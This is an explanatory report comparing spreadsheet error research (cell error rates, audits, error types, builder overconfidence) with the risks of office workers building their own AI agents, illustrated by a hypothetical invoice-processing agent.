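# Error rates and oversight failures when non-engineers build their own AI agents

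## What does it mean for a non-engineer to build an AI agent, and why compare it with a spreadsheet?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal a person has set. The steps can include reading files, searching a database, changing a record and sending email. Building one used to be a programmer's job, but office software now lets an accountant or a recruiter do it by writing instructions in plain language and connecting the agent to a few online accounts.

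An end-user developer is someone who builds a software tool for their own or their team's work without being a software professional. Clerks, analysts and managers have built tools that their employers came to rely on since spreadsheets reached office desks around 1980, and researchers have studied the mistakes in those tools for most of that time. There is much less evidence on agents, and it is more recent. The spreadsheet record is therefore the natural place to start, as long as the comparison separates the findings that apply to agents from those that don't.

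### How an office worker builds an agent

Jitterbit (2026), a vendor of automation software, distinguishes AI agents from other office AI tools by how much the program does itself. At a low level, the AI retrieves live company data but cannot act on it. At the next level, an assistant finds data or suggests an action, and a person carries it out. At the agentic level, the program performs the task itself through its connections to other systems.

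To build an agent, an office worker needs four things. Written instructions set out the goal and how to reach it. Connections give the agent data and tools, such as a mailbox, a folder or the accounting system. Permissions set what the agent is technically able to read, change, send or delete. A trigger, such as a time of day, a new email or a colleague's request, starts the agent.

None of this requires the worker to write code. Low-code platforms, which let people build applications from menus and diagrams, had already reduced the need for programming, but their users still had to understand the platform's components and limits. According to TechTarget's *Citizen developers move AI closer to the work*, the hurdle is now understanding a problem well enough to describe it, rather than knowing how to code or use a low-code tool. This hurdle may not be lower, because a description complete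 enough for a program to follow unsupervised is what engineers call a specification, and writing good ones is a large part of their work.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a clerk in the accounts department of a mid-sized firm spends two days a week on supplier invoices, which arrive as email attachments. The clerk takes an afternoon to build an agent that reads each invoice, matches it to the firm's purchase order, updates the ledger (the record of what the firm owes and has paid) and emails the supplier to confirm or query the bill.

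| Part | What the clerk set up | What the clerk also decided |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Match each invoice to its order, enter it in the ledger, write to the supplier if the two disagree | How close a match has to be; what to do with a part-delivery, a credit note or a second copy of the same invoice |
| Data and tools | The accounts mailbox, the order list, the ledger, outgoing email | That the order list is up to date and that every attachment is a genuine invoice |
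| Permissions | The clerk's own login | That the agent may alter old ledger entries as well as add new ones, and that nobody reads an email before it goes out |
| Trigger | Any new message in the mailbox | That the agent runs at night, through holidays and after the clerk has changed jobs |

The clerk made every decision in the right-hand column, whether or not they thought about it. Suppose the firm orders 100 chairs for £8,000, and the supplier delivers 60 of them and bills £4,800. Working by hand, the clerk would recognise a part-delivery and leave the order open for the rest. The agent's instructions don't cover this case, so the model has to fill the gap, and it might enter the £4,800 and close the order. When the bill for the remaining £3,200 arrives, the agent finds no open order and emails the supplier to dispute a valid invoice. No error message appears. This is a silent failure,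 meaning a wrong result or action that produces no visible sign.

People who do a job by hand settle the odd cases as they come up, so even a careful clerk may never have put the rules into words. Building a tool means settling those cases in advance.

### From the data processing department to the do-it-yourself tool

In early business computing, commercial staff sent batches of data to a central department and got batches of results back, while analysts and programmers designed the system. This was changing by 1982, when the Butler Cox Foundation, a London consultancy's research service, published *End-User Computing*. The report distinguished people who played a "direct, active and creative part" in developing their own systems from the passive majority who received reports or used what others had made. End-user computing has kept roughly that meaning and refers to people outside the IT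 department building and running the tools they use.

The spreadsheet did most to spread end-user computing. A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a value or a formula that calculates from other cells, so anyone who can set out a budget on paper can make one that recalculates itself. *Batch Spreadsheet for C Programmers* (2012) dates the modern era of interactive spreadsheets from VisiCalc in 1979, followed by Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983 and Excel in 1985. Butler Cox named VisiCalc as one of the products drawing business users into "do-it-yourself" computing. Its typical example of a user-built application was an accounts department's system for giving management monthly financial analyses. Most of the organisations it surveyed accepted that end-user computing would be very hard to control, but they saw no need to train such users in systems work, a view that Butler Cox called short-sighted.

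*The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) helps explain why a company would let its staff build their own software. Rockart and Flannery interviewed about thirty users of a timesharing system at a manufacturer they call APEX. The system was a central computer that staff reached from terminals and mostly programmed in a language called APL. User computing at APEX had grown from nothing in the early 1970s to a quarter of operational data processing spending. The main attraction was speed, since a user who went to the traditional systems group faced a wait of at least eight months before anyone started work.

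The systems users had built were often vital to the business and poorly documented. One person had developed a model that turned the company's plan into sales targets for each region, and was the only one who maintained it. Regional analysts wrote their own programs on top of the model, and the results fed the system that set salesmen's bonuses. APEX had standards for documentation and coding, but they were rarely applied because they covered only systems "critical to the business", and the user decided whether a system was critical.

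Rockart and Flannery also found that between 70% and 80% of "end users" built nothing themselves and ran programs made by somebody else, often a colleague in the same department who was good at APL. These local experts didn't think of themselves as programmers, even when they spent most of their time programming, so most felt that documentation wasn't part of their job. This evidence comes from one firm and thirty interviews, though the researchers saw a similar pattern emerging at six other companies. The invoice clerk fits the pattern well, because once the agent works, the colleague at the next desk will want one.

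American end users already outnumbered data processing professionals by 33 to 1 in the mid-1980s, according to *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing*, an essay by a consultant named Sisson. Sisson recalled an official at Bank of America wondering how all the loan officers with VisiCalc were reaching their decisions, but still favoured giving people the tools. Sisson argued that withholding them would do more harm than a few bad decisions, and that people who work with data every day are better placed than head-office staff to spot errors in it. The second argument is a serious one, and it applies to the invoice clerk too. But Sisson also held that only the normal, controlled transaction system should update the company's master files. The clerk's agent writes to such a file based on its own reading of an invoice.

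Researchers soon began publishing warnings about user-built software. Alavi and Weiss (1985), in *Managing the Risks Associated with End-User Computing*, listed the risks at each stage in the life of a user-built application and proposed matching controls. Eleven years later, Edberg and Bowman (1996), in *User-Developed Applications*, still found many prescriptions for managing users who develop software but little direct study of how well those users do it. Much of the measurement came from research on spreadsheets, where experiments and field audits had begun in earnest by the early 1990s.

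Meanwhile, end-user computing grew. Ko, Abraham and colleagues, in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, cite a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work. Many of these users write formulas or queries, though not all of them build anything. Panko and Port (2013), in *End User Computing*, compared end-user computing to dark matter because it is enormous and important yet largely invisible to IT departments, researchers and management.

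Low-code platforms then extended it from calculations to small applications and automated workflows, and language models have extended it to agents. TechTarget describes a consulting firm, Ducker Carlisle, whose AI specialists could not keep up with requests from colleagues. This resembles the APEX backlog of forty-odd years earlier. The firm invited staff to build their own tools, and about 80 of its 200 employees volunteered, from departments including research, sales, HR and finance.

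### What the two kinds of builder share

Agents can be compared with spreadsheets because of who builds them and how they are tested and maintained. An accounts clerk knows invoices far better than a software engineer does, but usually has no training in specification, testing (trying a tool on cases with known answers before relying on it) or maintenance (keeping it right as prices, staff and systems change). *An investigation of end user development success* (2002), a doctoral thesis at Murdoch University, attributes the risks of user-built applications mainly to the drop in quality that comes with too little training. McGeady and McGouran (2009), writing from within an Irish bank in *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets*, say that standards for development, testing and change control are usually poor or missing.

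A language model supplies some of the missing expertise, since it can write code that the clerk could not. But it can't account for a supplier that always bills in instalments unless someone tells it or the records show it, and gaps of that sort have little to do with coding.

Organisations can also come to depend on programs written for private use. Ko and colleagues point out that such a program may turn out to have wider value, and its untested code, full of bugs that have not yet surfaced, then suddenly needs an engineer's attention. It does not always get that attention. A member of the support staff at APEX remarked that "prototype" had become a buzzword for a quick and dirty system that ends up lasting for years. TechTarget similarly warns that a personal shortcut built with AI tools can quietly become part of how a department works, with nobody sure who owns it or what happens if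 it breaks. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) studied 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents from 1995 to 2026 and concluded that the mistakes have stayed the same for three decades while organisations have given the spreadsheets more authority. The most obvious limit of the comparison is that a person usually has to act on a spreadsheet's output, whereas an agent can act by itself.

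An error, in either a spreadsheet or an agent, is anything in the tool or its output that departs from what the task required. A wrong ledger entry is an error, and so is the gap in the instructions that caused it. The two need to be counted separately because one gap can produce hundreds of wrong entries. Spreadsheet researchers often count errors in the tool itself, as the share of cells that are wrong. An agent has no cells, so a count of its errors is more likely to be a count of bad outcomes, which isn't directly comparable with a spreadsheet's cell error rate.

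Detection means finding an error that exists, and the detection rate is the share of existing errors that a check finds. If the ledger holds twenty wrong entries and a month-end review finds twelve, the rate is 60%. In an ordinary office, nobody would know that the total was twenty. A control is a rule, check or technical limit that an organisation uses to prevent, find or contain errors. The firm might require a second signature on large bills, compare its ledger with suppliers' monthly statements, or let the agent draft emails but have the clerk send them.

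### How many workers build agents

The most direct figure comes from a September 2026 survey of over 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, a website that lists agencies for hire. Tilo (2026) reports in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* that 64% of respondents had tried to build an AI agent and 95% of those who tried had succeeded, so about 61% of the sample had built one. Employers seem to approve, as 71% of employees said that their company encouraged them to build agents.

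The 61% figure is not a reliable estimate for all workers, because Tilo does not explain how Clutch found its respondents, and Clutch has a commercial interest in the subject. An earlier Clutch survey report, *AI and Leadership* (Hicklen, 2026), is by the company's content marketing manager and points readers to its list of AI agencies. The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as an agent, and their definitions may have been loose. In *The AI Agent Report*, a survey by the software vendor Productive, no group of users had a clearly accurate idea of what an agent is, and heavy users of AI defined it no better than occasional ones. One respondent compared an agent to Clippy, the animated paperclip assistant formerly in Microsoft Office. In Clutch's results, the most common use by far was writing, editing or summarising (83%), which a plain chatbot can do. Data entry or processing,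 the kind of task the invoice agent handles, came to 56%.

Figures for organisations are much lower. Forkast, a news site, cites a 2026 survey of chief information officers by the research firm Gartner in which only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and a Deloitte report that puts production-ready systems at 11%. These figures conflict with Clutch's less than they seem to, because they count companies rather than people. Chief information officers are also badly placed to count user-built agents if Panko and Port are right about how little IT departments see of user-built tools. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, treats "bottom-up experimentation" as a way of adopting AI alongside automation directed from the top, but interviews can't measure how common the practice is. Most likely, building agents has become ordinary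 among office workers, and the share who have built something that acts on its own is well below 61%, though nobody has a good estimate of that share.

Among employees in Clutch's survey who had built an agent, 91% said it had access to company data. This included customer or client data in 73% of cases, internal documents in 51%, employee or HR information in 49% and financial records in 33%. While 74% said they knew exactly what data their agents could see, most also reported problems with the agents. Clutch doubts that confidence, because an agent connected to several systems may have access to more than its builder realises. An agent that runs on its builder's login, like the one in the accounts department, can reach whatever that login can, including records the builder has never needed to open.

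## How often do people make mistakes when they build spreadsheets?

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average cell error rate of 3.9%, or about one cell in 25, across 14 laboratory studies of 967 people working alone. Even this rate is often too high, because formulas use values from other cells, so one wrong entry near the start can make the final total wrong.

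### Experiments with a known answer

In a typical experiment, the researcher describes a small business problem, asks people to build a spreadsheet that solves it, and compares each spreadsheet with a correct solution prepared in advance. This comparison reveals every error that changes the result, which no audit of a real company's spreadsheet can guarantee.

*Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) used one of the simplest of these tasks. Panko, a University of Hawaii researcher who has collected many of the field's numbers, wanted to know whether earlier experiments had produced so many errors because their problems were hard or required accounting knowledge. This problem required little more than arithmetic. Participants had to price a bid for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, once in lava rock at $3 a cubic foot and once in brick at $2. Two workers would build it in three eight-hour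 days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for fringe benefits, and the bid had to include a 30% profit margin.

Seventy-two business students took the problem home in a sealed envelope and had 45 minutes to solve it. Only 6% rated it as hard, yet 27 of the 72 (38%) produced a faulty model. They made 30 errors in total. Panko's model solution has 25 cells, or 1,800 for all 72 students, so the cell error rate was 1.7%. In 11 of the 30 errors, the student forgot that the crew had two people. This mistake halves the cost of labour and lowers the brick bid from the correct $1,373 to $998. It is a bottom-line error, meaning a wrong value in a result that the spreadsheet is meant to produce.

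Harder problems produced more errors. In an earlier experiment by Panko and Halverson, business students working alone got 5.5% of cells wrong. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists error rates from 1.1% to 21% for people working alone, though the top of that range comes from researchers who counted mistakes before people could correct them. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) compares this to counting a typist's wrong keystrokes, most of which are gone from the finished document.

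Researchers also disagree about which cells to count. Some studies counted only formulas, but *The Wall and The Ball* (2008) also counted headings and labels, because a wrong label can mislead whoever uses the result. One error in that study left the calculations correct but could have given a decision-maker the wrong answer about two options, hydrogen and helium. Counting text changes both the number of errors and the number of cells, so error rates that include text aren't directly comparable with rates that don't.

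Professional programmers don't do much better. Panko compares the 3.9% with the error rates from four large collections of code inspections in industry, in which people read programs line by line looking for errors. The rates were 1.9%, 2.0%, 3.2% and 3.7% of lines, the last from 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T. The comparison is loose, because a line of code is not the same as a cell, inspectors miss some errors, and programmers take on harder problems than pricing a wall. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that office workers are unusually careless. Panko's explanation is that people go wrong in 1% to 5% of all simple but non-trivial mental steps, whether they are writing, calculating or programming.

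Powell and colleagues warn against applying error rates from laboratory studies to companies' spreadsheets. A laboratory spreadsheet is small, and one person builds it quickly and rarely uses it again. Companies' spreadsheets are typically large, and a team may work on one for months and then use it repeatedly, which gives people time to notice some of the errors.

### Spreadsheets in use

In the best-known figure from this research, Panko reports that 94% of 85 business spreadsheets contained errors. Inspectors spent several days examining each spreadsheet, and commercial auditors handled 75 of them. In another case, a team of three found 45 errors in a capital budgeting spreadsheet at the telephone company NYNEX, a cell error rate of 1.2%.

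In an earlier table, from 2000, Panko reported errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. The figure is low largely because 273 of the spreadsheets came from a single audit by the British tax authority, which reported only errors large enough to require extra tax and found them in 11% of cases. Among the remaining spreadsheets, a little over 60% had errors.

Older audits also tended to be quick. In a 1993 study by Cragg and King, one auditor spent an average of two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in a quarter of them. Audits differed in what they counted as an error, too. The accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand counted only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted only those with "major errors", but both reported an error rate of 91%.

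It matters at least as much that the 85 spreadsheets were not chosen at random. A company is most likely to pay an outside auditor to examine a model when a lot depends on it or when someone doubts it. Important models are often large, which gives errors more places to occur, but their builders may also take more care. The bias could therefore run either way, so the 94% figure for these models is not a reliable estimate for ordinary office spreadsheets.

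Powell and colleagues find further problems in the sources. Of the seven behind a slightly different version of Panko's table, three are unpublished, and most gave little or no information on what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for it. The weakest source is Lawrence and Lee's set of 30 project finance models. Auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of the distinct formulas in the first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. Leaving these models out lowers the 94% only to 91%. But they make up 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind another widely used figure, an average field cell error rate of 5.2%, so the criticism makes that figure unreliable.

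Even if the 94% figure is accurate, it is the share of spreadsheets with at least one error. A spreadsheet with one wrong cell out of 5,000 counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, and the figure doesn't measure whether any of the errors mattered.

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) provides the best-documented field evidence, from an audit of 50 working spreadsheets from consulting firms, a bank, a college and other sources. The auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering, with about ten hours' training. They ran two commercial error-finding programs on each spreadsheet, then read every formula they hadn't already reviewed. They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets (94%) and in 4,855 of the 270,722 formulas (1.8%).

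That rate depends heavily on whether hard-coding counts as an error. Hard-coding means typing a number, such as a tax rate, straight into a formula instead of giving it its own cell. The formula gives the right answer until the tax rate changes, so many researchers call hard-coding bad practice rather than an error. It accounts for 2,111 of the 4,855 cells, and without it the rate falls to about 1.0%. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, give the range for the 50 spreadsheets as 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. The largest spreadsheets also heavily influence the total, since the largest alone held over 63,000 formulas, nearly a quarter of the sample.

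The auditors of those 50 spreadsheets had no access to the builders and let a suspicious formula pass when they couldn't be sure it was wrong. In a follow-up with 25 volunteers at five organisations, Powell and colleagues raised 381 issues, discussed them with the builders, and concluded that 117 were errors. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors. Builders may be too lenient about their own formulas, and the researchers mostly ignored hard-coding this time. Still, if fewer than a third of the issues auditors raise are errors, Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% might correspond to an error rate nearer 2%.

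For finished spreadsheets, then, an error rate of 1% to 2% of formulas is better supported than 5%. This is below the laboratory average, which may be because people correct some errors while using a spreadsheet, but auditors also miss errors that an experimenter with the answer sheet would catch.

### From wrong cells to wrong totals

How can 1% or 2% of cells being wrong fit with errors in most spreadsheets? Let p be the chance that any one cell is wrong and n the number of cells that feed a result. A single cell is right with probability 1 − p. If errors occur independently, all n cells are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

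1 − (1 − p)^n

| Cell error rate (p) | Chance of at least one error in 25 cells | In 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

The formula roughly matches the results of the wall problem. At an error rate of 1.7% per cell over 25 cells, it gives about a 35% chance of at least one error, and 38% of the students' models had errors. But in the same paper, Panko overstates the effect by describing an error as almost certain at a 1% rate over only ten or twenty cells. The chances are actually about 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty.

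Errors are independent if a mistake in one cell doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, but copying formulas breaks this assumption. Spreadsheet users write a formula once and copy it along a row, which also copies any error in it. In an audit of 50 spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found that each distinct mistake affected ten cells on average. Suppose 100 cells consist of ten formulas, each filling ten cells, and copying introduces no new errors. At a 1% error rate, the chance of any error is then 10% instead of 63%, because the builder had only ten chances to make a mistake. So n should be closer to the number of formulas someone had to work out than to the number of cells.

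The formula also fails because some builders make more errors than others. Someone who misunderstands depreciation will probably get every depreciation formula wrong, while a careful colleague makes hardly any errors. When errors cluster like this, more spreadsheets are error-free at the same average error rate. In the 25-spreadsheet follow-up, Powell and colleagues found no errors in any of the five spreadsheets from one small consulting firm, while another organisation had two clean spreadsheets and two with 22 and 44 errors. They had asked for spreadsheets with at least 250 formulas. At a 1% error rate, the formula predicts errors in at least 92% of spreadsheets that size, but they found errors in 64%.

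The calculation therefore works well for a small model built cell by cell, but tends to overstate the risk in a large one full of copied formulas. A wrong cell also does not always produce a wrong total. Of the 117 confirmed errors, 47 had no effect on any figure.

### Slips, faulty reasoning and things left out

Panko and Halverson divided the errors that make a result wrong into three types. Mechanical errors are slips of typing or pointing, such as entering 84 for 48 or clicking on the wrong cell. Logic errors are wrong formulas, which occur when the builder chooses the wrong method or expresses the right one incorrectly. Omission errors occur when the builder leaves out something the task required, such as the second worker in the wall problem. The invoice clerk's failure to tell the agent about part-deliveries would also be an omission.

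The mix changes a great deal with the task.

| Experiment | Mechanical | Logic | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall problem (Panko and Sprague) | 3% | 44% | 53% |
| A different task (Panko and Halverson) | 23% | 45% | 31% |
| Income forecast, 82 people | 41% | 28% | 21% |

The figures for the first two experiments come from Panko's 2016 paper. Those for the income forecast, which add up to only 90%, come from *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008). Omissions are the most common error in the wall problem, largely because its wording packs the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day into two short sentences. Logic errors are common in all three experiments. Panko and Halverson compared the error types to several poisons, each deadly by itself, because removing any one type would still leave enough errors to ruin most large spreadsheets.

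The percentages make the boundaries between error types look firmer than they are. When Panko and Halverson independently classified 209 errors from one experiment, they disagreed only about one mistake, made by three participants, of adding expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. That agreement is excellent, but Panko and Halverson had invented the categories themselves. Panko later conceded that "mechanical" had combined slips of the hand with lapses of memory. Separating them splits the 41% in the income forecast into 19% slips and 22% lapses. Many of the lapses came from a passage with too many unit costs to remember at once.

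The division is hard to apply outside the laboratory, because an auditor who finds a wrong formula usually can't tell whether the builder mistyped it, misunderstood the business or misunderstood Excel. Powell and colleagues therefore used categories that an auditor can recognise from the cell itself. Of the 483 distinct mistakes in their 50 spreadsheets, 38% were hard-coding, 33% were references to the wrong cell and 22% were faulty logic. Only 3% were "omissions", but they used that word for formulas that point to a blank cell.

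Omissions, such as a cost nobody thought of, are very hard to notice in a finished spreadsheet. Field audits probably miss most of them, so the error rates they report are likely too low. In an experiment by Brown and Gould, nine experienced users built 27 spreadsheets, and counting omissions raised the share with errors from 44% to 63%.

### Does being a specialist help?

Brown and Gould's result suggests that experience does not guarantee a correct spreadsheet. Panko and Sprague tested the effect of experience directly by giving the wall problem to three groups of students, whose results appear in Panko's 2000 survey.

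| Group | People | Spreadsheets with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
| MBA students with at least 250 hours' experience | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Panko takes this as evidence that experience makes little difference, but the experiment was too small to detect even a large benefit. Four of the 17 experienced students got the problem wrong, and six would have matched the other groups' rate. The experienced students' cell error rate was half that of the novices.

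Several studies in other fields have also found that novices make about twice as many errors as experienced people. Panko cites a 1983 reference work on human error by Swain and Guttman, which gives multipliers for estimating error rates under different conditions. On tasks that need judgement, people with less than six months' practice make about twice as many errors as those with more. Practice makes no difference on routine step-by-step tasks in good conditions, and it helps very little beyond six months. Stress has a larger effect. Under moderately high stress, a skilled person doing a task that needs judgement makes five times the normal number of errors, and a novice makes ten times the normal number.

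The evidence that training in software development helps is more encouraging than the evidence for practice with spreadsheets. Edberg and Bowman had teams of end users and teams of information-systems students build the same five applications independently. The students, who stood in for professionals, produced higher-quality work and were much more productive. The gap might have been wider with experienced professionals. But five applications is a small sample, and because the quality scores covered technical design as well as defects, they can't be converted into a ratio of error rates.

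Inspections of professional software developers' code find errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, which suggests that training doesn't stop people from making errors. Testing takes about a third of developers' total effort, according to Panko, and leaves errors in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. Spreadsheet builders seldom test formally, so much of the difference in error rates between a professional's program and an accountant's spreadsheet may come from testing.

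## Why are builders so sure of work that contains errors?

A builder who believes a spreadsheet is right has little reason to test it. The nine experienced users in Brown and Gould's experiment each made at least one error, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident," a four on a five-point scale. This looks like overconfidence, meaning being surer of one's work than its measured correctness justifies, though it's hard to say how many wrong spreadsheets would be consistent with a rating of four.

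### Asking builders for a number

In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) asked builders to estimate the probability that they had made an error. If people judge their own work accurately, their average estimate should be close to the share of their spreadsheets that contain errors.

The first experiment involved 80 information systems majors who had all taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them heavily. They used a paragraph of text to build a two-year income forecast for a company selling slow cookers to restaurants. The forecast included prices, materials, labour, salaries, rent and tax. Thirty-five students worked alone and the other 45 in groups of three.

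The students working alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them (30 of 35) had made one. The groups estimated 13%, and 27% of their spreadsheets (4 of 15) were wrong. The groups were about as confident as the people working alone, so their estimates were closer to the truth almost entirely because their spreadsheets were better. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, in which accuracy falls much faster than confidence as a task gets harder. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who had been among the few to get it right alone, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

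Thorne and Ball (2008), in *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development*, say this experiment found overconfidence of 80% to 100%. Those figures are the shares of people whose estimates were below the whole group's actual error rate, so they include the five students who worked alone and made no errors. The gap between 18% and 86% is better evidence of overconfidence.

### What a warning achieved

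In the second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets, a slightly harder version of the income forecast and the bid for a wall. Before they started, Panko told 28 of them in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the forecast and 40% on the wall. The other 27 got no warning. This time the students estimated their chance of an error both before and after building.

| | Not warned | Warned |
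|---|---|---|
| Forecast: estimate before building | 40% | 60% |
| Forecast: estimate after building | 30% | 52% |
| Forecast: actually wrong | 85% | 68% |
| Wall: estimate before building | 34% | 53% |
| Wall: estimate after building | 31% | 34% |
| Wall: actually wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

Panko describes the warning as modestly successful, which seems fair. Warned students were more than three times as likely to get both spreadsheets right, but the numbers were small, at 7 of 28 warned students and about 2 of 27 unwarned students. Three-quarters of the warned students still got at least one spreadsheet wrong. The reported significance level of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that a warning could only help. A two-sided test gives roughly 0.08, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

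The warning improved the students' estimates more than their spreadsheets. On the forecast task, the final estimate was 55 percentage points too low among unwarned students and 16 points too low among warned students. Even so, the warned students, who had just read that 80% of their predecessors failed, put their own chance of failing at 60%. On the wall task, most of their extra doubt had gone by the time they finished.

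The participants were students earning course credit, and nobody was going to use their forecasts. The low stakes might explain careless work, but not why the students thought it was right. Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2008), in *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement to reduce risk*, also found overconfidence among 57 students who wrote formulas for turning marks into grades and got 80% of them wrong. When the same students supplied example data instead of formulas, 98% of their answers were right and their confidence roughly matched their results. The study's measure combines ratings of confidence and difficulty, so it is better evidence that overconfidence exists than of how large it is.

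### Can builders tell good work from bad?

In *User-developed applications: can end users assess quality?* (2002), Tanya McGill of Murdoch University in Australia compared builders' ratings of their own applications with those of independent experts. The ratings differed, and the results suggested that people with little experience may wrongly think their applications are high quality.

McGill, Hobbs and Klobas (2003), in *User Developed Applications and Information Systems Success*, made a similar comparison in a setting closer to work than Panko's laboratory. Their 79 participants were MBA students with at least two years' professional experience, and most had jobs. The students ran simulated manufacturing companies in teams for 13 weeks, and the game counted for half their course grade. Any spreadsheets they built to help with their decisions were optional and ungraded.

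After four weeks, each student rated their own spreadsheet on 40 points of quality, and two academics who taught spreadsheet design rated it on the same points. The academics largely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). The builders' ratings had no statistically detectable relationship with the academics' (a coefficient of −0.09). Builders who rated their spreadsheets higher were more satisfied with them, and more satisfied builders believed more strongly that the spreadsheets were helping them perform. That belief was unrelated to how well their companies did in the game.

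This failing differs from the one in Panko's experiments. The lack of correlation means that builders could not tell whether their spreadsheet was among the better or the worse ones, but it doesn't show that they rated their work too highly. The ratings also covered much more than errors.

McGill and colleagues suggest that the result may arise because builders don't know enough to judge quality, or because they are too closely involved with something they made themselves. McGill, Payne and Bennett's *System quality, user satisfaction and end user development* provides some support for the second explanation. In that study, people were more satisfied with better applications when somebody else had built them, but not when they had built them themselves.

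Other studies suggest that builders can judge their own work reasonably well. In *The Effect of End User Development on End User Success*, McGill (2004) had 159 spreadsheet users build a tool for choosing between car rental companies, then answer questions with their own spreadsheet and with one by a participant of similar knowledge. The users were more satisfied with their own spreadsheet, but they also performed better with it, so some of their preference was justified. *An investigation of end user development success* concludes from a laboratory experiment that end users judge quality realistically when the application is small or moderate in size.

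Spreadsheet size can't fully explain why that conclusion differs from Panko's results, because the wall problem needs only 25 cells. More likely, the studies measured different things. Someone can correctly judge that their spreadsheet is tidier and more useful than most and still badly misjudge the chance that its total is right, and the second judgement matters more to anyone relying on that total.

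### Why experience does not correct the estimate

Panko's explanation starts with the fact that people notice very few of their own errors. A wrong answer often feels the same as a right one. When people are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, about half immediately say that the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, but they are as comfortable with their answer as with a correct one. In the 1980s, Carl Martin Allwood watched students solve math problems and saw them make many errors without suspecting that anything was wrong.

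Builders catch some errors as they work, and these are the ones they remember. Each correction feels like evidence that they are good at finding mistakes, but it equally shows that they make them. The warning experiment fits this account, since the students' average estimate of their chance of making an error fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards. This support is weak because fixing errors leaves fewer of them, which justifies some increase in confidence. Panko also did not test whether the students who fixed the most errors gained the most confidence.

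The errors that remain usually produce no message and no visible fault, so a builder who doesn't test has no way to learn about them. Skipping the test also brings an immediate reward, because the builder finishes sooner. Panko compares this to speeding, which gets a driver home earlier and rarely causes a crash.

After ten years, a builder may have made hundreds of spreadsheets without ever learning how many were wrong. Research on other kinds of expert suggests that this lack of feedback contributes to overconfidence. Expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of every hand, estimate their chances accurately. Blackjack dealers see just as many cards but have no reason to study the outcomes, and they estimate chances no better than anyone else. Panko cites two experiments from the 1980s in which repeatedly telling people whether their answers were right reduced or removed their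 overconfidence. Programmers who log their own errors are typically shocked by how many they make.

Experience with spreadsheets also seems to teach people the software more than how to check their work. In *Spreadsheet Knowledge*, McGill and Dixon (2001) gave 60 business students a 32-question test. Students with more years of spreadsheet experience knew more about Excel-style features (a correlation of 0.52), but hardly any more about how to design a spreadsheet (0.05). The correlation between experience and knowledge of quality assurance was 0.22, too weak to be statistically reliable in a sample of that size. Students who rated their own skill highly tended to score well overall, mostly because they knew the features. Such a person could easily mistake fluency with the program for the ability to get a forecast right.

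However, McGill and Dixon report that in an earlier version of McGill's 2002 study, experienced builders judged the quality of their spreadsheets more realistically than novices did, although the spreadsheets were no better. Experience may therefore reduce overconfidence somewhat, perhaps because colleagues eventually complain about some of the mistakes. The direct test, which Panko called for in 2003, would be to have people build a series of spreadsheets and go through their errors with them after each one. The warning experiment was only a substitute, because the students learned about other people's errors and not their own.

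Builders also misjudge how the chance of error grows across a whole spreadsheet. Students in the warning experiment put their chance of making an error in any single cell at 12.5% on average, several times the usual rate. If errors are independent, that implies a 99.6% chance of at least one error in the 42-cell forecast, yet the same students were far too optimistic about the whole spreadsheet. Panko (2008) says in *Thinking is Bad* that many people who hear of a 5% error rate per formula expect a 15% or 20% chance of an error in the entire spreadsheet. With 50 separately written formulas, the chance is about 92%. More feedback on individual formulas might not correct this mistake.

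### Overconfident, or content with "close enough"?

When Powell and colleagues interviewed builders in their follow-up audit, many weren't especially surprised to hear about possible errors in their spreadsheets. Some said they knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen that it gave the right answer. Others called a result "close enough", or said that it was unimportant or that nobody used it any more. These interviews suggest a different reading, that builders believed their work was good enough for its purpose rather than free of errors. They were often right, since many of the confirmed errors changed no figure.

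This is a serious objection to treating every unfixed error as a sign of overconfidence, and it could well explain why people in offices leave known flaws alone. But it can't explain Panko's experiments, where the question was about the chance of an error and a spreadsheet counted as wrong only if its final figures were wrong. Errors in final figures can be too large to dismiss as close enough, as when a bid leaves out half the cost of labour.

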